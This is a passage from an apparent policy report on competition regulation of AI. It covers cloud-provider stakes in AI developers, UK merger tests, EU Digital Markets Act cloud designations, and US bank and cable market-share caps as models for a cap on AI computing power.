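At least one cloud company had a right to be consulted by the AI developer's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. One contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was on the cloud company's platform. The developer also could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

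The flow of information may matter more than these rights, because all three cloud companies build models that compete with their partners'. One of them saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train models on its partner's output. Another company in the study described engineers embedded with the partner as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone.

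An investor could have all these advantages without voting rights, but they don't show that the investor controls the developer. The staff took no position on whether anything was illegal, and noted that companies had used their consultation rights to varying degrees. The study's influence on later enforcement is unclear. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), called its significance uncertain because it dates from the Biden administration.

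### Two British reviews and the tests they failed

The CMA may investigate a deal only if it is a "relevant merger situation". In 2024 that meant passing two main tests:

1. **Control.** The two businesses cease to be distinct because one gains control over the other. The lowest level of control is "material influence" over the other's commercial policy.
2. **Size.** Either the target's UK turnover is above £70 million, or the two businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.

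The CMA also normally had only four months to act after a completed deal became public. Meeting all these conditions only allowed the CMA to examine whether the deal harmed competition.

Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not meet the control test. Microsoft bought €15 million of a €120 million issue of bonds that could convert into shares. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would have converted into less than 1 percent of the company, with no board seat and no veto. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) also considered whether Mistral depended on Microsoft in other ways. Microsoft was to supply a relatively modest part of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral remained free to sell its models through Amazon and others.

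Under the decision, a contract for computing power or distribution can also amount to material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can shape the developer's commercial policy. Exclusivity and restrictions on how the developer sells its technology would both count towards material influence.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, was its primary cloud provider for certain workloads, and could advise its management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. But the partnership did not meet the size test, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent.

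The technology trade association CCIA (2024) had argued that no such product existed, because the only apparent overlap was in developing large AI models, where the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors. The CMA therefore did not decide in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) whether Amazon had material influence. A $4 billion investment escaped review because the size test measured a young company's sales in one country, which are a poor guide to how capable its models are or how fast it is growing.

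Parliament has since changed the size test. In January 2025 the ordinary turnover threshold rose to £100 million, and the CMA gained the power to review a deal if one party supplies at least 33 percent of some product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, provided the other has some link to the country. The two no longer need to supply the same product or service. If Amazon has a third of the British cloud market, the same partnership would now meet the size test, and the CMA would have to decide the question of influence.

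### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for investigation, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. But under British law, a company that already has influence over another creates a new merger only when it moves to a higher level of control, for example from material influence to de facto control, and the CMA did not find that Microsoft had done so.

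Microsoft met the control test in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was probably too small to meet any test of size. By the time OpenAI was large, there was no new change of control to review. A threshold tied to a single event can miss influence that a company acquires early and cheaply.

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and had paid $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's accounts (2026). The stake is probably smaller now. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has built a stake of roughly 5 percent. If OpenAI issued new shares to Amazon, Microsoft's stake fell to a little under 26 percent, not counting any other fundraising.

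The contract has loosened as well. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April:

- OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company. They still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

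The partners now depend on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and reported a $3.2 billion gain on it in July (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which a table of market shares would list as independent rivals.

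### Counting influence and dependence

One solution is to count influence and dependence as well as ownership. British law already allows this in principle. Economic dependence alone can give an investor material influence, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*. But the material influence test has no numerical threshold, and MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* objects that it is vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. This might deter investors.

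A threshold would make the test more predictable. For example, a cloud company could be required to notify the regulator whenever it held a stake in a developer and supplied more than half of that developer's computing power. Microsoft's deal with Mistral would have fallen below this threshold. However, a ten-person start-up would exceed it, since start-ups often rent all their computing power from one provider. Adding a minimum investment of $1 billion would exempt the start-up and still cover Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, if Amazon supplied more than half of Anthropic's computing power. The CMA's published decision omits Amazon's share as confidential.

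The companies reply that these deals created competition. After the CMA's decision, Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was helping to "spur entry and competition" (Jersey Evening Post, *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Microsoft made the same argument about Mistral. On this view, a stricter rule would have protected Google, which already had its own chips, data centres and research lab.

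The high cost of training AI models favours companies with many customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Training a $5 billion model costs $500 per customer if the developer has 10 million customers, but $5 if it has a billion. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that such economies of scale may push the industry towards fewer companies, even though its current leaders compete fiercely. A newcomer has to raise the money before it has the customers, and the FTC's staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing power for the developers they studied.

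The results also support the companies' argument. OpenAI and Anthropic now use computing power on a similar scale to Google DeepMind's, and neither could probably have reached that scale on ordinary venture capital. If regulators had blocked the partnerships, Google might well face fewer serious rivals today.

This is a good argument for letting cloud companies supply money and chips, but a weaker one for all the rights they obtained in return. Anthropic or OpenAI could have trained the same models without showing an investor its weekly revenue or giving that investor's cloud equal access to each new release. It is less clear whether exclusivity was necessary. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April 2026 and still earned $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter that year, but without it Microsoft might have refused to invest in 2019.

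A dependence threshold would therefore do the least damage if crossing it triggered a review of the contract instead of blocking the investment. The regulator could allow the investment, prohibit access to a competitor's confidential data, and set an end date for exclusivity. It would need to repeat the review as the developer grew, because a regulator that checked only in 2019 would have seen a small research company and had little reason to object.

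Even then, the regulator would need a deal to review, and Google largely builds its own data centres and trains its own models.

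## The EU's Digital Markets Act and the designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Unlike merger law, the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to a company because of its size, even if it has grown without acquiring other companies. The Act sets thresholds for large digital platforms, presumes that any company above them is a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers, and gives gatekeepers a fixed list of duties. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, had designated seven gatekeepers by April 2026: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

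On 8 December 2026 the Commission extended the duties to the cloud services Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Neither had reached the Act's user thresholds, so the Commission had to use a slower route, which took more than a year.

### From thresholds to duties

The Act covers ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

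1. The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It also offers the same core platform service in at least three EU countries.
2. That service had at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU in the last financial year, and at least 10,000 yearly business users established there.
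3. The service passed both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

The figure of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. A company that passes all three tests has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties apply six months later, so a company has to comply about ten months after passing the tests. The third test delays the start of this process. A service that first passed the user thresholds in 2024 would have to pass them again in 2025 and 2026, so the presumption could not apply before 2027, which is a long delay given how quickly AI changes.

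The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its service is not an important gateway. Apple did this in November 2025, when it notified the Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had passed the thresholds. Ten weeks later the Commission agreed that neither was an important gateway, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

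A gatekeeper may not combine people's personal data across its services without their consent, or rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. It must also let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules, and up to 20 percent for a similar breach within eight years. After three findings of non-compliance in eight years, it can open an investigation that may end in a forced sale of part of the company or a temporary ban on acquisitions. Both remedies require repeated breaches, so the Act's thresholds do not cap a company's size.

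The Commission can also suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances, it would threaten the company's economic viability in the EU, or grant an exemption for public health or public security. It must publish its decision and review it at least once a year. The grounds for a waiver are narrower than in the invented rule, under which a minister could waive the limit for any published reason.

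### Why the thresholds missed the largest clouds

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives AWS about 28 percent of the global cloud market and Azure 21 percent. Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the DMA's financial threshold, and both were already gatekeepers for other services, such as Amazon's marketplace and Microsoft's Windows. However, their clouds did not meet the thresholds for the number of users.

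The problem is how the Act counts those users. It defines a cloud's end users as the people or organisations that use the cloud service itself at least once a month and pay for it in some way. If an airline runs its booking site on AWS and 5 million people buy tickets there every month, those passengers probably don't count, because it is the airline that pays Amazon. The airline may not count as a business user either, because the Act counts only businesses that provide their own cloud services on Amazon's infrastructure.

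Kirkwood notes that cloud providers mostly sell through contracts with organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. ICLE, a US law and economics think tank that criticises the Act, goes further, arguing that a cloud's ultimate users are largely indirect and don't resemble the users the Act was designed around. The EU has roughly 33 million businesses. If each counted as one user, a provider that served all of them would still be well short of the 45 million threshold.

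The Act allows the Commission to designate a company below the thresholds if an investigation finds that it has a significant impact on the EU market, is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and holds an entrenched position. The Commission announced investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It opened a third investigation the same day into whether the Act can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing.

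On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it expected to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. AWS and Azure were the EU's largest and second-largest clouds, and their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced their competitors'. Customers appeared to face lock-in and high switching costs. The companies' AI tools and partnerships had also become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand that AI created. Those partnerships presumably include the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had escaped merger review in Britain.

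The final decisions of 8 December confirmed these findings. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* adds that both clouds have held leading positions for nearly two decades, and that proprietary technical features make switching difficult. For example, a company that has built its software around a database available only on AWS would have to rewrite that software before leaving. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until June 2027.

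The investigations took 55 weeks, compared with about nine weeks for designating a company that has notified the Commission and doesn't contest the presumption. Judging each case on its merits also gives the companies more to dispute. Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). ICLE objects that this was the first designation with no quantitative support. Apple's iPadOS also missed a threshold when the Commission designated it, but it had about eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the required number of end users.

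Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud, Faisal reports. When the investigations opened, a Commission spokesman said that Google was "playing a less important role for now", according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*. AWS has 28 percent of the global market, Azure 21 percent and Google Cloud about 14 percent. A threshold based on market share would have made the choice easier to defend, but someone would still have had to set it. A threshold of 25 percent covers only AWS, 20 percent covers AWS and Azure, and 10 percent covers all three.

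Google also owns more AI computing power than Amazon or Microsoft, which would matter a great deal under a limit on AI capability. It matters little under the Digital Markets Act, because the Act covers gateways between businesses and customers, and Google uses many of its chips itself.

### What the cloud companies now have to do

Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud services. Amazon and Microsoft may not restrict users' ability to switch between software services on their clouds, and they must let users move their data out continuously, in real time and free of charge. Legislators wrote few of the other duties with clouds in mind.

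The Act's restriction on using customers' data could still be important for AI. A gatekeeper may not use the non-public data that its business customers generate on its service to compete with them. If Mristral ran its models on Azure, Microsoft could not use data from that activity to improve competing models. This would address part of what the FTC's staff found in the American partnerships, where one cloud company planned to train models on its partner's output. The restriction might not cover information that a developer hands over as a condition of investment, such as weekly revenue figures, because it doesn't come from using the cloud.

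The Act's duties don't limit how large AWS or Azure may become or how many data centres they may build. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, however small, but only if the deal would give them control of the other company. A minority stake like Amazon's in Anthropic would probably not count.

The third investigation may lead to new duties. The Act allows 18 months for this type of investigation, so the Commission's report is due in mid-May 2027, about three weeks before Amazon and Microsoft must comply with the existing duties.

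### Where ChatGPT and other AI assistants stand

In April 2026 OpenAI was not a gatekeeper, and no AI assistant was among the 23 services that the European Commission had designated. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says only that the Commission will further assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. As ICLE points out in a white paper, even an important AI service can make its provider a gatekeeper only if it fits one of the Act's existing categories, such as search engines, web browsers or virtual assistants.

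The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. ChatGPT clearly processes requests, but whether it meets the rest of the definition probably depends on how people use it. An assistant that books a table through a restaurant's app gives access to another service, while one that only explains a tax form arguably doesn't.

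The business-user threshold is another obstacle. ChatGPT has about a billion users worldwide, so it almost certainly has more than 45 million in the EU. But a virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offered an app for it, or made an existing app accessible through it, during the year. An assistant used by every adult in Europe would not trigger the presumption if only 9,000 European developers had connected apps to it.

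The Commission could designate such an assistant after an investigation, as it did with the clouds. It could also look into whether AI services need a category of their own, an option that the law firm Slaughter and May discusses in *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*. To add a category, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass.

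Even a new category would probably depend on user numbers, as the existing ones do, rather than on what a model can do, so it would miss unreleased models.

For now, the Act affects AI mainly through the services already on its list. Euronews (2026) describes a risk that dominant firms will build their own AI into operating systems and search engines. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to other companies' AI services and share its search data. The Commission has also used ordinary antitrust law, for example to investigate Meta's ban on competing AI assistants on WhatsApp. The Act has therefore not replaced case-by-case enforcement, even for companies it covers.

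### Fixed thresholds compared with case-by-case enforcement

The American cases against Google show how slow the alternative, antitrust litigation, can be. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 the same judge restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. A second case, over advertising technology, began in January 2023, led to another finding of illegal monopoly in April 2025, and also ended without a break-up.

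The Digital Markets Act imposes a similar duty to share search data, which has applied to Google since March 2024, about 18 months before the American ruling. The Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, four months after the Act began to apply. It had to prove only that Google was large enough and that its services were important gateways, not that Google had done anything wrong.

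But companies do not always comply once a duty takes effect. The January 2026 proceedings on search data began almost two years after the duty took effect, which suggests that it was still unclear what the duty required in practice. Meta's case was also slow. In late 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users either to let it combine their personal data for advertising or to pay for a subscription. The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024 and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, roughly 0.1 percent of the company's annual revenue. Meta then promised a less personalised free version from 2026. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases and closed three. At least three of the remaining four had been open for 22 months or more.

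The Commission argues in its review that achieving the same results through individual competition cases would have taken significantly longer and cost more. The Commission proposed the law and now enforces it, and it had only about two years of experience to draw on, but the comparison with Google supports its claim about speed. Fixed thresholds save time mostly at the start, by settling which companies have duties, and save much less when a company disputes what a duty means.

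Companies also have more room to lobby after designation than before it. A company above the thresholds can do little to contest its status, because its evidence must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. After designation, however, the Commission enforces the Act mainly through continuous discussions with gatekeepers. Its review acknowledges strong calls from businesses, civil society and academics for more openness about these discussions. A limit on AI computing power might leave less to negotiate if exceeding it simply triggered a ban on further purchases, whereas a duty to give competitors "fair" access to chips would probably lead to the same long discussions.

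Companies can also plan to stay below predictable thresholds. The Act forbids splitting up a service to avoid them, but a company may reduce its number of users. Meta removed business users from its Marketplace service, leaving fewer than 10,000 in 2024, and the Commission took the service off the list in April 2025. There is less reason to regulate Marketplace as a gateway if few businesses depend on it, even though removing them could look like evasion. Similarly, an AI developer that sold chips to stay below a limit would serve the limit's purpose, provided it didn't rent them back.

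### Wrong targets, delayed products and old numbers

Critics can point out that the thresholds caught Apple Maps, which the Commission then decided was not an important gateway, and missed the two largest clouds in Europe. Missing the clouds was much more serious. The Act listed cloud computing from the beginning, yet the first duties for a cloud service will apply only in June 2027, four years after the Act took effect. The rebuttal procedure corrected the Apple Maps error in ten weeks. A limit on AI could therefore use fairly low thresholds, if companies had a quick way to show that they were harmless.

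Gatekeepers also complain about the cost of complying, and some want the Act abolished or substantially changed. The Commission replies that the costs fall on a handful of very large companies and that smaller ones pay nothing to comply. The Act can also delay new features for users. Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Act, and they reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. It is hard to tell how much of that delay the Act required, since Apple chose when to release the features and had an interest in making the Act look burdensome. But any rule that applies to new products before anyone has shown harm carries a real risk of delaying them.

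For AI, the strongest objection to the Act's thresholds is that they come from an earlier period. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. CGC, a research centre at Spain's IE University, describes the cloud investigations as a turning point for the Act's ability to address forms of market power it was not designed to capture (CGC, 2026).

The Commission can update how it counts users under the Act unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, but changing the threshold of 45 million users requires new legislation. This division makes sense for a limit on AI too. Regulators would need to revise the conversion of new chips into H100-equivalents every year or so, while a legislature kept control of the percentage that one company may hold. This would not be a complete safeguard, because a generous conversion rate can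 help a company as much as a higher limit.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. The Commission may then apply only the duties needed to stop the company from gaining that position by unfair means. It didn't need this power for AWS or Azure, which were entrenched long before the Act existed. Using the power on a fast-growing AI developer would avoid the three-year wait, but the Commission would have to predict the company's future position and defend that prediction in court without a threshold to rely on.

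## Two older caps on company size: US banks and cable television

The Digital Markets Act gives large companies extra duties but lets them keep growing. Two older American rules set a maximum share of a national market. Since 1994 regulators have had to refuse most interstate mergers that would give one bank more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. In 1993 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, decided that no cable television company could serve more than 30 percent of subscribers. The bank limit is still law, but a federal appeals court rejected the cable limit in 2001 and struck it down permanently in 2009.

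### What the two bank limits count

The 1994 limit was part of a law that let banks from different states merge. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* bars regulators from approving an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10 percent of all deposits at insured US institutions. The count includes the bank's affiliates, so a banking group can't stay under the limit by dividing its deposits among subsidiaries. A separate limit of 30 percent applies within each state, and states may change or waive that limit but not the national one.

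Congress added a second limit in 2010, after the financial crisis. It covers other large financial companies as well as banks, and it is based on liabilities, roughly what a company owes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), a company may not take over another if its liabilities would then exceed 10 percent of the total for all financial companies.

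The law has an unusual definition of liabilities. In the text the Federal Reserve publishes, a US company's liabilities are its risk-weighted assets minus its regulatory capital, which absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $500 billion in US government bonds, which carry a risk weight of zero, $500 billion in ordinary business loans, which count in full, and $60 billion of capital. It owes about $940 billion, but only $440 billion counts under the law. If the bank sells $100 billion of bonds and lends the money to businesses, its counted liabilities rise to $540 billion, although it owes no more than before.

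The choice of measure decides which companies are over the limit, as it does for AI. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015) put total liabilities at about $21.63 trillion in 2015 and the 10 percent limit at $2.16 trillion. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had risk-weighted assets of about $1.65 trillion at the end of 2022, even before subtracting its capital. That was well below the 2015 limit on liabilities, but the bank already held more than 10 percent of deposits.

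### Why a bank may grow past 10 percent

JPMorgan could lawfully exceed the deposit limit because both limits apply only to acquisitions. If a bank with 9.5 percent of deposits wants to buy a healthy bank with 1 percent, the regulator has to refuse. If the first bank instead attracts new customers until it holds 11 percent, it breaks no rule and doesn't have to shrink, but it can no longer buy a healthy bank in another state, however small.

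There are practical reasons for this design. A merger requires an application, which the regulator can refuse. Growth through new customers requires no application, and capping it would force a bank to turn depositors away. The invented rule for AI computing power also leaves growth without mergers uncapped. That gap is probably wider for AI because the largest companies already add most of their capacity by buying chips and building data centers.

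The effect of the bank limits on concentration is hard to measure because a merger that nobody proposes leaves no record. The deposit limit clearly influenced some deals. When Bank of America bought FleetBoston in 2004, the combined bank held just under 10 percent of US deposits. Yet both Bank of America and JPMorgan had passed 10 percent by 2023. The number of US commercial banks fell from more than 10,000 in 1994 to about 4,000, mostly through mergers too small for either limit to affect.

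The limits probably kept the few largest banks from buying one another while they were healthy. Without the limits, four banks with 10 percent of deposits each could merge into one with 40 percent. If mergers alone drove consolidation, the deposit limit would leave at least ten banks, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 1,000, far below the 1,800 at which US agencies start to presume harm.

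### How JPMorgan bought First Republic

First Republic, a Californian bank with many wealthy customers, lost around $100 billion of deposits in the first three months of 2023, after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank set off a panic. On 1 May the state regulator closed it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took it over and sold most of the business to JPMorgan the same day.

The 1994 law lets the regulator approve a merger that would exceed the 10 percent limit if it involves a bank "in default or in danger of default", or one that the FDIC is assisting. The 2010 law has a similar exception, which requires the Federal Reserve's written consent. It also exempts acquisitions that barely increase a company's liabilities.

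JPMorgan took on about $92 billion of deposits and $173 billion of loans, which raised its share of US deposits by about half a percentage point. Smaller banks, including PNC and Citizens, had also bid, but the law generally requires the FDIC to choose the offer that costs its insurance fund least. The FDIC estimated that JPMorgan's offer would still cost the fund $13 billion.

There was a good case for allowing the sale. A slower process could have spread the panic, and excluding the largest bank from the auction might have cost the insurance fund more. But the 1994 exception gives no preference to smaller buyers, and the least-cost rule favours whoever can pay most. In a crisis, that is often one of the largest banks, since frightened depositors tend to move their money to them. Although the limit stopped JPMorgan from buying healthy competitors, the sale was the second time in 15 years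 that a crisis had let it buy a very large failed bank. In 2008 it bought Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, from the FDIC.

### How the FCC arrived at 30 percent

The cable limit had a more specific purpose. A new television channel needs cable companies to carry it, and in 1992 Congress worried that a very large cable company could make a channel fail by refusing. It told the FCC to choose a numerical limit so that no company, or group acting jointly, could "unfairly impede" the flow of programmes to viewers.

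The D.C. Circuit's *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the calculation that the FCC used in 1999:

1. A new channel needs 15 million subscribers to survive. That was 18.56 percent of all subscribers, including those with satellite television, and the FCC rounded it up to 20 percent.
2. A channel reaches only about half the customers of the companies that agree to carry it, because of limited channel capacity, the programming tastes of particular cable companies and other factors.
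3. The companies that carry the channel must therefore serve 40 percent of all subscribers between them (20 divided by 0.5). The FCC called this share the "open field".
4. If the two largest companies both refuse the channel, they can have at most 60 percent between them, or 30 percent each.

In general, let *v* be the share of all subscribers a channel needs, *p* the fraction it reaches at companies that carry it, and *n* the number of large companies that refuse. The cap is then:

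cap = (1 − v/p) / n

With *v* at 0.20, *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 2, the cap is 30 percent. If only one company refuses, the cap rises to 60 percent. The cap therefore depends as much on how many companies refuse together as on anything the FCC measured.

Like the bank limits, the rule was aimed mainly at acquisitions. The FCC did not count customers a company won by laying cable in competition with an existing operator, or customers in areas where the company received a franchise after October 1999. The court observed that the rule's "main bite" was on companies that gained subscribers through mergers.

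### The first defeat, in 2001

The court accepted that the government could prevent any single company from becoming large enough to make a channel fail by refusing to carry it. But on the FCC's figures, this justified a cap of 60 percent. To justify a 30 percent cap, the FCC had to show either that two companies might conspire to refuse a channel, or that the law protected channels from two companies that refused independently.

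The FCC had almost no evidence of conspiracy. Its main argument was that companies collude less when there are more of them. The court replied that this is true of any number of companies, so it can't show where the limit should be. The court also saw nothing "unfair" in two companies independently deciding not to carry a channel.

The FCC also argued that more cable companies would mean more varied programmes. The court asked whether going from 100 possible combinations of companies to 101 would really matter. This is a strong objection to any cap justified only by the claim that more competitors are better, because that claim would equally support a limit of 30, 10 or 3 percent.

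Because cable companies choose which programmes to show, the Constitution's protection of free speech applies to them. The FCC therefore had to show that the limit restricted no more speech than necessary, a stricter test than courts apply to most economic rules.

The same ruling rejected a second limit, under which a cable company could fill no more than 40 percent of its channels with programmes from its own affiliates. The court wrote that the FCC seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". It did not demand precision, and acknowledged that nobody could show why 40 was better than 39 or 41, but it said the FCC had to explain why 50 was too high and 30 too low. The Institute for Law & AI's comparison with speed limits would probably satisfy the court on the choice between nearby numbers, but it doesn't help explain why a much higher or lower number would be wrong.

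The court sent the 30 percent limit back to the FCC and told it to consider satellite television. Satellite companies served only 15.4 percent of subscribing households, but they were gaining nearly three million customers a year while cable gained one million. A cable company that refused to carry a popular channel might lose customers to them.

### The second defeat, in 2009

The FCC took until 2008 to finish its new calculation. It now assumed that only one company would refuse a channel, which should have raised the cap to about 60 percent, but the calculation again produced 30 percent.

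| Step | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | about 80 million | about 96 million |
| Customers reached at companies that carry it | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field needed | 40% | 70% |
| Large companies that refuse | two | one |
| Cap | 30% | 30% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the third row. With the old figure of 50 percent, the new calculation would have given a cap of about 60 percent. The FCC had lowered the figure because cable companies were putting most new channels in digital packages that fewer customers bought. In the D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the judges found it somewhat surprising that channels had become harder to distribute when cable systems had room for many more of them. They responded to the new calculation again producing a 30 percent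 cap with a sarcastic "mirabile dictu", Latin for "wonderful to relate".

The rule failed because of how the FCC treated satellite television. By then, satellite companies served about 33 percent of subscribers, and the two largest each had more customers than any cable company except Comcast. The FCC counted these customers in the total, but it used data from 1984 to 2001 to estimate how many subscribers a channel needs. It also left satellite out of its figure for how many customers a channel reaches. The FCC said that adjusting for satellite competition would be "quite difficult".

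Instead, the FCC argued that competition from satellite was weak. It said, for instance, that switching was costly, but almost half of satellite customers had switched from cable. It also pointed out that satellite companies didn't sell telephone or internet services, although both large ones had teamed up with telephone companies to offer packages. The court called the rule arbitrary and struck it down without giving the FCC a third attempt. It said general antitrust law would still protect competition.

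No cable company was over the limit at the time. Comcast, the largest, had 25 percent (Yao, 2009, *Court rejects cap on cable market share*). But a Comcast executive stated in the case that the company would have seriously pursued a particular acquisition without the limit. This is direct evidence that a cap can restrain a company before it reaches the threshold.

The 30 percent figure also continued to matter for a while after the rule ended. When Comcast tried to buy Time Warner Cable in 2014, it offered to give up about three million customers to stay below 30 percent. It abandoned the deal in 2015 because regulators objected, partly because of the power the merged company would have had over internet services that relied on its broadband connections. The deal would have met a limit on television subscribers even though it looked dangerous on another measure. Antitrust law worked in that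 case, but it did not keep the industry fragmented. Local cable operators have since combined into a couple of national companies, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*.

### Who chooses the number

The 10 percent bank limits survived and the FCC's cable limit did not, even though the FCC published a detailed calculation for its number and neither bank law contains one. One reason is that Congress itself set the bank limits. American courts usually let Congress pick an economic threshold as a political compromise, but they require an agency to support its number with evidence. Banks also had no free-speech claim comparable to the cable companies'.

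An AI limit set by an agency would therefore be easier to challenge than one set by Congress. AI developers might also argue that a cap on models or their users restricts speech. That argument would be weaker against a cap on chips, because owning hardware is less closely related to choosing what to publish.

One weakness of putting a number in a statute is that Congress seldom revisits it. The 10 percent limit on deposits is 32 years old. It adjusts automatically as total deposits grow, but not when savers move money into funds that don't count as deposits. Similarly, the FCC counted satellite customers in its total from the start of its 1999 calculation, but the rule still failed because the other inputs were out of date.

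Market changes would challenge any such calculation sooner in AI than in cable. By Du's figures, OpenAI's share of inference services roughly halved in three years, about the time an agency might need to write a rule and defend it in court. Downloadable Chinese models could give AI customers an alternative, as satellite did for cable customers. An agency would need to update every input on a fixed schedule, perhaps yearly, and be willing to raise the cap when the new figures justified it.

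### What a calculation for AI might look like

The FCC's formula can be adapted to computing power. Suppose a new AI developer needs 10 percent of the world's capacity to compete with the leaders, which is close to what OpenAI uses. Suppose also that it can rent a quarter of the capacity of any owner willing to deal with it, because the rest is already in use. The willing owners must then have 40 percent of the world's capacity between them. The cap on each owner depends on how many of the largest might refuse:

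- 60 percent if one refuses
- 30 percent if two refuse
- 20 percent if three refuse

Google, with about 25 percent, would be under the second cap and over the third. A regulator would therefore need evidence about whether the large owners would refuse together. The evidence so far mostly suggests they would not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent chips to outside developers, and Google rents them to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own models. They might behave differently if one of them believed its own lab was about to pull far ahead, but the 2001 ruling suggests that a court would want more than that possibility.

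A cap derived this way protects new developers from being shut out of the market, but it has little to do with the danger that motivates a concentration limit, which is a company or government powerful enough to ignore courts and voters. A formula based on that danger would require estimates of how large a lead in capability would give its holder that power, and whether other companies could catch up in time. These are much harder to measure than the number of television subscribers, so a legislature probably has to choose the cap by judgement, as Congress did for banks, and be open about doing so.

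### What happens in a crash

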